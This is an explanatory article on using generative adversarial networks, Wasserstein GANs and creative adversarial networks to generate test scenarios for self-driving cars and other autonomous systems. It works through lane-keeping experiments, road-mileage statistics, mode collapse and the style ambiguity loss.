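# Generating novel test scenarios for autonomous systems with generative and creative adversarial networks

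## What is a test scenario, and why have machines invented them?

Autonomous systems are machines, such as self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots, that sense their surroundings and act without a person steering them. Engineers test these machines before they are used, and much of that testing takes place in computer simulation. Researchers now often use software to create the roads, weather and other traffic for these simulations. This software includes generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. A variant, the creative adversarial network (CAN), is also trained to depart from the known categories in that data. It appeals to testers because it might produce situations that nobody has thought of.

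The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose behaviour a test examines. The scenario is the surroundings and events that the system goes through in one test. The simulator is the program that computes what happens when the system runs in the scenario, and the oracle is the rule for deciding whether the system passed or failed.

### A lane-keeping test from start to finish

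The system under test in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) was a car's lane assist feature, which is meant to keep the car in its lane without human help. The researchers had no source code or design documents for it and could only run it in a driving simulator called BeamNG.tech. The scenario was a road with no other traffic. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), which uses a later edition of the same benchmark, describes the setting as a two-lane road on a flat field of grass.

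Each road began as five numbers between −0.07 and 0.07, one for the curvature of each stretch. A program started at the middle of the bottom edge of a square map, 200 units wide, and headed straight up. It followed each curvature for 15 units, placing a point at the end of each stretch, and the simulator joined the starting point and these five points into a smooth road. A check then rejected roads that crossed themselves, turned too sharply or ran off the map. About 48% of roads generated from random curvatures passed. When Peltomäki and colleagues instead placed six points at random on the map, 0.36% passed.

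As the car drove, the simulator recorded what share of its body was outside the lane. Engineers call this kind of test closed-loop because each turn of the wheel changes where the car is and therefore what it meets next. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes similar tests, in which the run stops as soon as the car breaks the out-of-bounds rule or reaches the finish line. Under the oracle used by Peltomäki and colleagues, a test failed if more than 95% of the car's body was outside the lane at any point in the run. A car with 90% of its body outside the lane therefore passed, and a lower threshold could have found more failures on the same roads. Counts of failing tests from two experiments are comparable only if both use the same oracle.

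Two of the roads looked very similar, and the experimenters judged that a human would drive equally well on both, but the car scored 0.26 on one and 0.99 on the other. Someone choosing tests by eye would have had no reason to pick the second.

According to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021), the driving agent that ships with BeamNG.tech has perfect knowledge of the virtual road. A test like this one therefore examines how the car plans and steers, but not its cameras.

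Most scenarios include more than a road. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving*, define a driving scenario as a combination of three sets: the static environment, the initial condition and properties of everything that moves, and the behaviour of those moving things over time. The lane-keeping test specifies only the static environment. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023), in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, describe several levels of detail at which people write scenarios. "A car follows a winding road" is a functional scenario, written in ordinary language. A logical scenario gives a permitted range for each of five curvatures, and choosing a value for each one makes it a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run.

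### Why road testing alone cannot show safety

The obvious alternative is to drive the real car on real roads until its record is long enough to judge. At the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long that would take. Suppose that a car gets through any given mile without a fatality with probability R. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. A developer whose cars have driven n miles without a death can then claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for the distance gives

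n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The death rate was nearly the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

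The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they were about as deadly as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that it would take 30 billion miles to validate a car a thousand times safer than a human driver.

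Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that a few million failure-free miles could settle that comparison. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

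The RAND calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) showed how much prior confidence changes the mileage needed. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million fatality-free miles to show that they are at least as safe, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues name simulation and the verification of safety subsystems as sources of such confidence, so the first assessor's saving of some 200 million miles over the RAND figure rests on evidence gathered off the road.

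Evidence from road miles can also go out of date. Zhao and colleagues point out that a redesign after a fatal failure could make the earlier fatality data obsolete, and most of Waymo's published comparisons pool every software release to date. An average over many miles can also hide problems in particular situations. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and another incident (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and its favourable crash figures cover only surface streets, so they do not contradict the ban. But the company had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, and its cars kept entering construction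 zones. Engineers in that position need to test the next software release on many different roadworks. Waiting for these to turn up in traffic is slow, and it exposes other people to the failures that testing is meant to find.

Simulation removes that danger. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it makes rare and hazardous situations repeatable and cheaper to test, and allows many runs in parallel. The drawback is a reality gap, the difference between what happens in the simulated test and in the corresponding real situation.

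### Where scenarios came from before

Experts write scenarios by hand, and regulators sometimes prescribe them. Schütt and colleagues note that European Union rules in effect since August 2022 set the minimum test scenarios for some functions, including lane keeping. Handwritten scenarios are easy to read and debate, but they contain only what their writers thought of. The two near-identical roads above show that a failure may bear little resemblance to anything an expert would single out. A developer who knows a fixed list in advance can also tune a car to it.

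Scenarios taken from recordings of real traffic are not limited by the author's imagination. A tester converts a stretch of logged driving into a simulation and puts the system under test in the place of the original car. The events are real, but ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, and Ding and colleagues name the rarity of useful events as the usual problem with replay. Accident records avoid this problem because they start from crashes. Schütt and colleagues cite work that drew typical scenarios from 216 accidents, many of them useful for testing how a car deals with two-wheelers. However, these records contain human mistakes, and a machine may make different ones. Plain replay is also flawed in closed-loop testing, because the recorded cars do not react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind it still follows its recorded path.

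Random generation needs no experts or recordings, though it can also extend a small set of recordings by moving a pedestrian or changing a speed. It doesn't favor any type of failure, so it is a fair baseline. In the lane-keeping experiment, it tested about 338 roads in two hours and found 8.7 failures on average, roughly one in 39. For a fault a thousand times rarer, the same method would usually find nothing. Stepping through the values at regular intervals doesn't solve this problem. Schütt and colleagues describe experiments on a perception network in which isolated bad results fell between the grid points, and making the grid finer stopped helping beyond a certain point.

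Search uses the outcome of each test to choose the next. Gambi and colleagues built AsFault, a tool that refines virtual roads until the car leaves its lane. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates found so far. Frenetic, another genetic algorithm, found an average of 21.5 failing tests among about 201 roads in the two-hour experiment. It creates some of its roads by taking one on which the car has failed and mirroring it, reversing it or swapping its halves. This is efficient, but a search that has found one weakness tends to keep exploiting it. Ding and colleagues warn that generation aimed at a system's failures concentrates on a small set of scenarios unless the designer adds some reward for variety. Schütt and colleagues observe that an optimiser cannot guarantee that it has found the worst case. A search also optimises only what its score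 measures, so one that maximises lane departure does not favour roads that a highway engineer would build.

These gaps explain much of the interest in software that generates scenarios. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of corner cases, the unexpected events that an autonomous car may struggle with. Sixty-two of the studies generated such cases, and about half of those combined generation with methods for identifying the cases.

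### Realism, difficulty, diversity and novelty

A test is realistic if its scenario could occur in the world where the system will work. It is difficult if it brings the system close to failure or makes it fail. For cars, a common measure of difficulty is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Diversity is how much the tests in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how much a test differs from what existed before it, whether earlier tests or the data that a generator learned from.

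Tests can easily have one of four qualities, realism, difficulty, diversity or novelty, without the other three. A recording of a gentle motorway bend in dry weather, one of hundreds like it in the test set, is only realistic. A hairpin tighter than any real road, rerun from last week's batch with tiny changes, may be difficult enough to throw the car out of its lane every time, but it is neither realistic nor new, and the batch has no variety. A long spiral and a slow zigzag on an endless empty plain are diverse, but both are unrealistic, easy to drive and left over from last year's tests. Novelty alone is the easiest to achieve. A road painted in purple checks would be a new test, but no such road exists, a batch of copies adds no variety, and the paint will not affect a driving agent that receives the shape of the road directly.

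The hard part is getting several of these properties at once. Ding and colleagues argue that testers want many scenarios that are physically possible as well as risky, and that most existing methods fail to combine realism with danger. Peltomäki and colleagues describe a conflict between finding many failing tests and finding different ones, because the quickest way to find another failure is to search near the last one. Realism and novelty also conflict when a generator learns from recordings, since the safest way to make a scenario look real is to keep it close to the recorded examples.

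### What a generator can produce

What a generator should produce depends on the system under test. To test perception, the part of a car that recognises objects, it has to supply sensor data, such as camera images or point clouds from a laser scanner. Ding and colleagues say that generating high-quality sensor data directly is quite difficult. To test planning and control, the generator can produce only the movements of other road users, either as fixed trajectories or as policies, which are rules for how a simulated driver reacts to the tested car. Trajectories are easier to control but less flexible than policies.

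A generator can also produce layouts, such as the course of a road or the rooms and obstacles that a robot must navigate. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites test generation for drones and for the surroundings of mobile robots. The output may also be a set of numbers that a simulator turns into a scene, as with the five curvatures of the lane-keeping test. Peltomäki and colleagues kept to five because neural networks are hard to train on a small number of examples with many dimensions, and each example required a simulator run.

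## How does a GAN learn to generate, and why does it imitate?

A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a candidate, such as an image, a trajectory or the five curvatures of a road. The discriminator takes an example and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator.

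### One round of training

Suppose that the training data are recorded trajectories of cars changing lanes. Before training, the generator's output is noise. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors and run them through the generator to get a batch of generated trajectories. Draw an equally large batch of recorded ones.
2. Run both batches through the discriminator. Adjust its weights slightly, so that its output rises for recorded trajectories and falls for generated ones.
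3. Draw fresh random vectors, generate new trajectories and run them through the discriminator. Leave the discriminator's weights alone this time, and adjust the generator's weights slightly so that the discriminator's output rises.

Step 3 is possible because the two networks form one continuous calculation. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change to each of the generator's weights would change the discriminator's output. The generator never receives a recorded trajectory, only corrections through the discriminator.

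One formula covers both networks. Write D(x) for the discriminator's output on a recorded example x, and G(z) for what the generator makes of a random vector z. The objective is

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, over recorded examples in the first term and random vectors in the second. Training the discriminator raises V and training the generator lowers it, hence the name minimax. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for recorded trajectories and 0.1 for generated ones, V is about −0.21. If it outputs 0.5 for everything, V falls to about −1.39.

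In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues recommend that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) in step 3 instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training the discriminator rejects generated examples with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any correction. Maximising log D(G(z)) corrects the generator in the same direction, but the correction is about a thousand times larger when the discriminator's output is 0.001.

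### Why the best generator reproduces its data

Let p(x) be how often an example x occurs in the data and q(x) how often the generator produces it. For a fixed generator, each x contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If 3% of the recordings contain hard braking but only 1% of the generated trajectories do, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 for hard braking, and the generator's next update makes hard braking more common. If the generator overshoots to 9%, the output drops to 0.25 and the next update makes hard braking less common. The updates stop changing the frequency only when it matches the 3% in the recordings and the output is 0.5.

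Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The lowest possible value is therefore −log 4, the −1.39 above, and the generator reaches it only when q equals p. The ideal GAN thus reproduces the data distribution exactly, including the share of uneventful motorway driving.

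This proof assumes networks of unlimited flexibility and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round. Real networks meet neither condition, but the result still shows what the objective rewards. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), who wanted to generate original art, objected in *CAN* that nothing in the objective pushes the generator to explore. They pointed out that a generator could fool the discriminator just by reproducing the training pictures.

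### The rare cut-in

For a tester, this success is a problem. Take a dangerous cut-in, in which another car swerves into the lane just ahead, and suppose that it occurs once in 10,000 recordings. A perfect GAN also produces it once in 10,000 samples. The probability that 250 simulated tests include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

Sampling from the GAN would take about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of producing a cut-in. The random lane-keeping run tested about 338 roads in two hours, and at that pace 30,000 tests would take more than seven days of simulation. Replaying randomly chosen recordings would produce cut-ins just as often, but the GAN can generate one that nobody recorded, with a slightly different speed or gap.

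Generating a scenario takes only one pass through the network, so it needs much less computation than simulating one. A tester could generate a million scenarios, keep the hundred or so cut-ins and simulate only those. Picking out the cut-ins requires a program that recognises them, so this method works only for dangers that somebody has already described.

A real GAN may do worse than the perfect one. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), which studies tabular data, describes rare categories disappearing from a GAN's output. A set of 20,000 recordings would contain about two of these cut-ins, so a generator that produced none would do only slightly worse on its objective.

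### Mode collapse

A generator can stop producing even common events. Suppose that half of the recorded cut-ins come from the left and half from the right, so the data have two modes, or clusters. Suppose also that, during training, the generator produces 70% left and 30% right. The best discriminator then outputs 0.42 for a cut-in from the left and 0.63 for one from the right. While the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by producing only cut-ins from the right. If it does so, the retrained discriminator outputs 0.33 for the right and 1 for the left. The generator now does best by producing only cut-ins from the left, and this switching can continue indefinitely.

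*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) shows this with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. A standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster, covering no more than one at a time. The generator covered more clusters when its correction included how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates. On a set of images with 1,000 modes, with a discriminator half the size of the generator, looking ten updates ahead raised the number of modes covered from 628 to 817.

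Looking at samples is a poor way to detect dropped modes because, as Metz and colleagues note, dropping modes generally makes samples look better by letting the generator concentrate on the most typical examples. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) based a better test on the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. Similarly, if a generator can make N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. They used a program to find the most similar pairs of generated faces and judged them by eye. Batches of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing near-duplicates, which suggests that the GAN could generate at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in its training set. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so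 memorisation did not explain the lack of variety. For another GAN, trained on cars, batches of 50 images were enough to find near-duplicates at the same rate.

Newer training methods have reduced the problem. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that scores each generated example relative to a real one, so the generator cannot succeed by moving all its output just past a single boundary between real and generated. A GAN trained with this loss covered all 1,000 modes of a test set like Metz's, while one trained with the classic loss and the same stabilising penalties covered 693. This is good evidence that a GAN need not drop modes that are equally common, as these were, but little evidence about whether it would keep a mode that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data.

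*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes generators that cover every mode but lose the variation within each one, because they turn many different random vectors into nearly the same output. Such a generator would produce cut-ins from both sides, but always at about the same speed and distance.

### What the Wasserstein GAN changes

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates another weakness of the classic objective with two parallel lines. All the real points lie on one line and all the generated points on the other, a distance θ away. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 for any nonzero θ and zero when the lines coincide. Its gradient is therefore zero whenever the lines are apart, so it can't guide the generator toward the real points.

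Their replacement is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. For the parallel lines, the distance is θ, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. The distance also increases when the generator leaves out some of the variety in the training data. Suppose the cut-ins in that data start 3.5 metres to the left or right of the tested car, half on each side. If the generator produces only the right-hand kind, half of the probability has to travel 7 metres, so the distance is 3.5 metres. If it produces 30% on the left, only 20% has to move, and the distance is 1.4 metres.

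Computing the least work directly is impractical for complicated data, but an equivalent formula makes it something a network can learn:

W(p, q) = max over f: E[f(x)] for real x − E[f(x)] for generated x.

Here f may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1, so the scores of two examples cannot differ by more than the distance between them. A network called the critic serves as f. Its score can be any number, whereas a discriminator outputs a probability. If the left-hand position in the cut-in example is −3.5 and the right-hand one is 3.5, a critic that scores each position x as −x gives the recordings an average score of 0 and the all-right generator an average of −3.5. The gap of 3.5 equals the Wasserstein distance.

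This makes training easier because a better critic gives the generator better corrections, whereas a discriminator that becomes too good stops giving useful ones. It should also help variety. Mode collapse arises when the generator adapts to a discriminator that has not yet caught up, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training the critic to its optimum before each generator update makes collapse impossible. They saw no mode collapse in their experiments. However, the argument holds only if the critic is fully trained, and their algorithm updated it just five times for each generator update. They also reported that training sometimes became unstable at high learning rates or with certain optimisers.

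The hardest part is keeping the critic's slope within its limit. Arjovsky and colleagues forced all the critic's weights into a narrow range, which they called a terrible way to enforce the limit. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that this restricts the critic to overly simple functions, so they instead penalized the critic whenever its slope departed from 1. They then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both their method and the classic objective. At a moderate threshold for image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the new method, 42 succeeded with both and 11 with neither. At a higher threshold, 90 failed with both. They cautioned that they had chosen the range of designs to show where their method works well.

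Later work has cast doubt on the explanation for this success. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found that the critic's loss is not a meaningful estimate of the distance, and that estimating the distance more accurately on small batches gives worse images. They attribute the success to the limit on the critic's slope. Huang and colleagues add that the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues can keep training from settling, because it holds the slope near 1 even when the generator already matches the data. A tester who picks a Wasserstein GAN for its variety therefore still has to measure the variety of its output.

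Mode collapse is one reason GANs are typically no longer the first choice for generative tasks, according to *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025). Many developers now use diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in many small steps.

### Asking for a category, and moving through latent space

An ordinary GAN offers no control over which kind of example it generates. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) added this control by feeding a label y to both networks. D(x) becomes D(x|y) and G(z) becomes G(z|y), and the rest of the objective stays the same. They trained their GAN on handwritten digits, and the generator drew a seven when given 100 random numbers and the label "7". The discriminator also needs the label because it would otherwise accept a well-drawn three when the requested digit was a seven.

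With recordings labelled by type of event, a tester could ask a conditional GAN for 250 cut-ins and, if it worked perfectly, get 250. This would solve the 2.5% problem, but only for labelled categories with enough examples. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that a conditional GAN can collapse on classes that are much rarer than others, generating a single pattern for such a class. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey, also finds that conditioning only partly relieves mode collapse. If the training data contained only one cut-in, all 250 generated cut-ins might be versions of it.

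The other means of control is the random vector. The space of all such vectors is called the latent space. A trained generator always maps the same vector to the same scenario, and usually maps nearby vectors to similar ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one vector to another, the generated digit gradually changed into a different one. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that this is useful for testing because a small step in latent space can change an object's pose, colour or style, which would be hard to do by altering pixels one at a time.

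Some vectors in this space also produce the rare cut-in. In a perfect GAN, their combined probability is 1 in 10,000, so random draws seldom select them. A tester can still choose them deliberately, given a way to find them.

### New combinations and new kinds of event

Although the objective rewards imitation, GANs can produce things that are absent from their training data. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) measured this using simple images with controlled features. One set showed coloured discs that varied in size, position and share of red, with about 2,000 possible combinations. When the training images contained only 10 to 20 of these combinations, the GAN reproduced them almost exactly. With about 100, it also generated many combinations that were not in the training images. GANs also generated new values of a single feature. After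 training only on images with six dots, the GAN produced images with four to nine.

The equivalent on the road would be a GAN that learns from cut-ins in dry weather and gentle lane changes in rain, then produces a cut-in in rain. That could be a valuable test. But Zhao, Ren and colleagues also found that each feature kept roughly its original frequency. A rare shape appeared in new colours, but no more often than before. By the same logic, some cut-ins would now happen in rain, but cut-ins overall would remain at one in 10,000.

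New combinations can also be wrong. The Stanford researchers give the example that a model should not paint swans black just because other birds are black. A traffic generator could combine a pedestrian's outline with a motorcycle's speed. In the researchers' experiments, the GAN kept producing new combinations even with a larger network or more images of the original combinations. A perfect GAN would have produced none of these new combinations, because they were outside the data distribution. This kind of novelty comes from imperfect learning, and the tester has little control over where it appears.

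If no recording shows a load falling off a lorry, the generator has no falling load to combine with rain or darkness. If it produced one by accident, p(x) would be zero, the best discriminator would output zero, and training would remove it. A GAN can therefore extend a tester's recordings to new mixtures of familiar elements, but its objective gives no reason to expect an unfamiliar element.

### Samples without probabilities

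Once a generated scenario has made the car fail, engineers will want to know how likely that scenario is on the road. A GAN generates samples without giving their probabilities, and Goodfellow and colleagues list the lack of an explicit formula for q(x) among the method's main disadvantages. The discriminator's output can't be used instead, because it only compares how often the scenario occurs in the real data and in the generator's output. In a perfectly trained GAN, it is 0.5 for both an everyday lane change and a once-in-a-decade pile-up.

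A tester can estimate how often a type of event occurs by generating many samples and counting. If 30 in a million contain a certain failure, the generator produces it about 0.003% of the time. This estimate applies to real traffic only if the generator's frequencies match those on the road, and a GAN is least likely to match them for rare events. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the probability of individual images by placing a smooth bump around each sample and adding up the bumps, but they warned that this works badly for data with many dimensions.

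Researchers have tried four ways to get more unusual or dangerous scenarios from a GAN than its training data would supply. The first is to condition the GAN on rare categories or give rare recordings more weight in training. The second is to change the loss, as in a CAN, whose style ambiguity loss penalises outputs that fit clearly into one known category. The third is to train the GAN on failing tests instead of ordinary driving, as the WOGAN algorithm does in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*. The fourth is to leave the trained generator unchanged and search its latent space for vectors that lead to failures. All four make the generated tests less like a random sample of traffic, so their failure rate can no longer be used to estimate how often the car would fail on the road.

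## How does a creative adversarial network seek novelty, and would that work for test scenarios?

A creative adversarial network (CAN) is a GAN whose training also pushes the generator away from outputs that fit clearly into one known category. Elgammal and colleagues built the CAN to make paintings in no established style. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used one to generate tests for an autonomous system. The nearest evidence comes from work on paintings, clothes and bicycles, and from testers who have looked for ambiguous images by other means.

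### Novel, but not too novel

The idea behind the CAN comes from two psychologists. Daniel Berlyne argued that people respond to a work of art according to its arousal potential, which is its power to make them alert or excited. He thought this depended most on the work's novelty, surprisingness, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlingness. People tend to prefer a moderate amount of arousal potential, because too little is boring and too much is unpleasant. Colin Martindale used this to explain why art changes. Viewers get used to what they have seen, so artists have to keep raising the arousal potential of their work, but only slightly, because viewers reject bigger jumps. Breaking with an established style is one way to raise arousal potential.

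Elgammal and colleagues applied this by training a network to stay close to existing art while avoiding its styles. Their loss directly increases only one of Berlyne's properties, ambiguity, and only ambiguity about style. Berlyne treated novelty as a separate property, the degree to which a work differs from what the viewer has seen before. The CAN method therefore depends on the assumption that pictures with no clear style will also be novel, and a tester who borrows the method has to make the same assumption.

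### Two heads and an extra loss

The training set contained 75,753 paintings in 25 labelled styles, ranging from 98 paintings for action painting to 13,060 for Impressionism. The discriminator passes each picture through six shared layers and then through two groups of layers, called heads. The realism head gives the probability that the picture is a real painting. The style head gives a probability for each style. It learns only from the real paintings and their labels, and the generator never receives a label.

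Write D_r(x) for the output of the realism head, D_c(k|x) for the probability that the style head gives to style k, and s for the true style of a real painting x. With K styles, the full objective is

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D_r(x) + log D_c(s|x)] + E[log(1 − D_r(G(z))) + L(G(z))],

where L is the style ambiguity loss. For a generated picture y, it is

L(y) = −Σₖ [(1/K) log D_c(k|y) + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − D_c(k|y))].

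Without L and the style term log D_c(s|x), this is the ordinary GAN objective. In the training procedure, L corrects only the generator.

Suppose there are three styles. If the style head gives each a probability of one third, each contributes about 0.64 to the loss. The total is 1.91, the lowest possible value. If the head gives the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely style contributes 2.61 and the others 1.54 each, so the loss is 5.70.

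L is a cross-entropy, a measure of how far the style head's probabilities are from a target, here an equal share for every style. A simpler choice would have been to maximise the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is also highest when all styles are equally likely. Elgammal and colleagues preferred cross-entropy because it strongly corrects a generator that starts producing pictures in an obvious style, such as recognisable Baroque paintings. If the style head's confidence rises from 98% to 99.8%, L rises from 5.70 to 8.75 and has no upper limit, whereas the entropy falls only from 0.11 to 0.02 and can never go below zero.

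An ordinary GAN does best by matching the frequencies in its training data, whereas a CAN's generator can lower L by producing pictures from the overlaps between styles more often than they occur in the data. The realism head limits how much the generator can over-represent these pictures.

### How viewers rated the pictures

In the first experiment, 18 people recruited online looked at pictures one at a time and judged whether an artist or a computer had made each one. They attributed the CAN's pictures to an artist 53% of the time and an ordinary GAN's pictures 35% of the time. The figure was 85% for Abstract Expressionist paintings and 41% for paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair. The comparison between the networks was uneven because the GAN's pictures were 64 pixels wide and the CAN's were 256 before the researchers enlarged them all to the same size.

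The second experiment used a GAN with the same resolution as the CAN, and the gap narrowed to 75% against 65%. The CAN's pictures were the same ones as before. Elgammal and colleagues put their higher score down to the order of the questions, since viewers now rated each picture on several scales from 1 to 5 before guessing who had made it. The average ratings were:

| Pictures | Liking | Novelty | Surprise | Ambiguity | Complexity |
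|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.13 | 3.54 | 3.34 |
| Ordinary GAN | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Abstract Expressionist | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.90 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.36 | 2.79 | 2.46 |

Viewers rated the CAN's pictures 0.19 higher than the GAN's for novelty, with standard deviations of about 0.5, and slightly lower for surprise. They rated the Art Basel paintings lowest for novelty, although the researchers had chosen them to represent the frontier of human creativity. The viewers were therefore probably not rating distance from the history of art. In a third experiment, viewers gave the CAN's pictures 3.3 out of 5 for seeming intentionally composed and the artists' paintings 2.7.

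Only the fourth experiment isolates the effect of the ambiguity loss. The researchers trained a version of the CAN that kept the style head but left out this loss, then showed art history students pairs of pictures, one from each version. The students chose the full CAN's picture as more novel 59.47% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper does not give the number of students or a significance test. The version without the loss produced hazy portraits, landscapes and buildings, while the full CAN's pictures had no recognisable subject. The loss clearly changed the output, but the students may simply have found abstract pictures more novel than hazy portraits.

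That change would worry a tester, because a traffic scenario is useless without recognisable road users, whereas a painting doesn't need figures. Ratings of art show whether people notice something unusual. They don't show how far a picture is from the training data, and Elgammal and colleagues did not measure that distance. Art ratings also have no equivalent of a test result such as a car leaving its lane.

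### The same loss applied to clothes

Clothes are a stricter test than abstract art because a garment has to be wearable. In *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks*, Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018) trained GANs on 4,157 photographs of clothes, labelled with seven garment types and seven textures. They applied ambiguity losses to the garment's shape, its texture or both. People rated 800 generated images for each model, with five ratings per image.

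An ordinary GAN scored 2.95 out of 5 for novelty of shape. Adding a head that learned the labels, without the CAN's ambiguity loss, raised the score to 3.32. Adding the ambiguity loss as well gave scores between 3.23 and 3.28, so the labels account for the whole improvement over the ordinary GAN. In a different network design, the ambiguity loss did raise the score by about 0.1 in two of three versions.

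Sbai and colleagues had more success with their own loss. The CAN's loss treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas theirs uses probabilities that sum to 1 and compares them all at once with equal shares. It scored 3.58 when applied to shape, and viewers liked those clothes best. So a loss of this kind can raise perceived novelty, but the result depends on the formula and the network.

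The researchers also measured how far each model's images were from the most similar training photographs. The ordinary GAN was the most novel by this measure, but it was viewers' second least favourite of the 21 models. Sbai and colleagues point out that a large distance can mean either a new design or a botched one. Distance has the same weakness for scenarios, since one in which a car jumps ten metres sideways between two frames is far from every recording but physically impossible.

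### From painting styles to manoeuvres

To build a CAN for testing, an engineer could replace the paintings with recorded trajectories and the styles with types of manoeuvre or accident. The realism head would learn to tell recorded traffic from generated, and the other head would learn to recognise the type of manoeuvre or accident. L would then penalise scenarios that clearly belong to one type.

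Nobody appears to have used a CAN to generate test scenarios. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies, and its introduction to GANs names three well-known designs but not the CAN. A fair trial would copy the fourth art experiment. It would train the same network with and without L on the same labelled recordings, run both sets of scenarios in a simulator and count the distinct failures each set exposed.

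A CAN might have three categories: cut-ins, merges and hard braking by the car ahead. In a merge, unlike a cut-in, the driver has to move over because the slip road is ending. If a driver on a slip road accelerates past the tested car and swerves in front of it with 150 metres of slip road left, the manoeuvre head might give this event 0.49 for a cut-in, 0.49 for a merge and 0.02 for braking. L is then 2.69, compared with 5.70 for a textbook cut-in at 0.98, so training would favour the mixed event.

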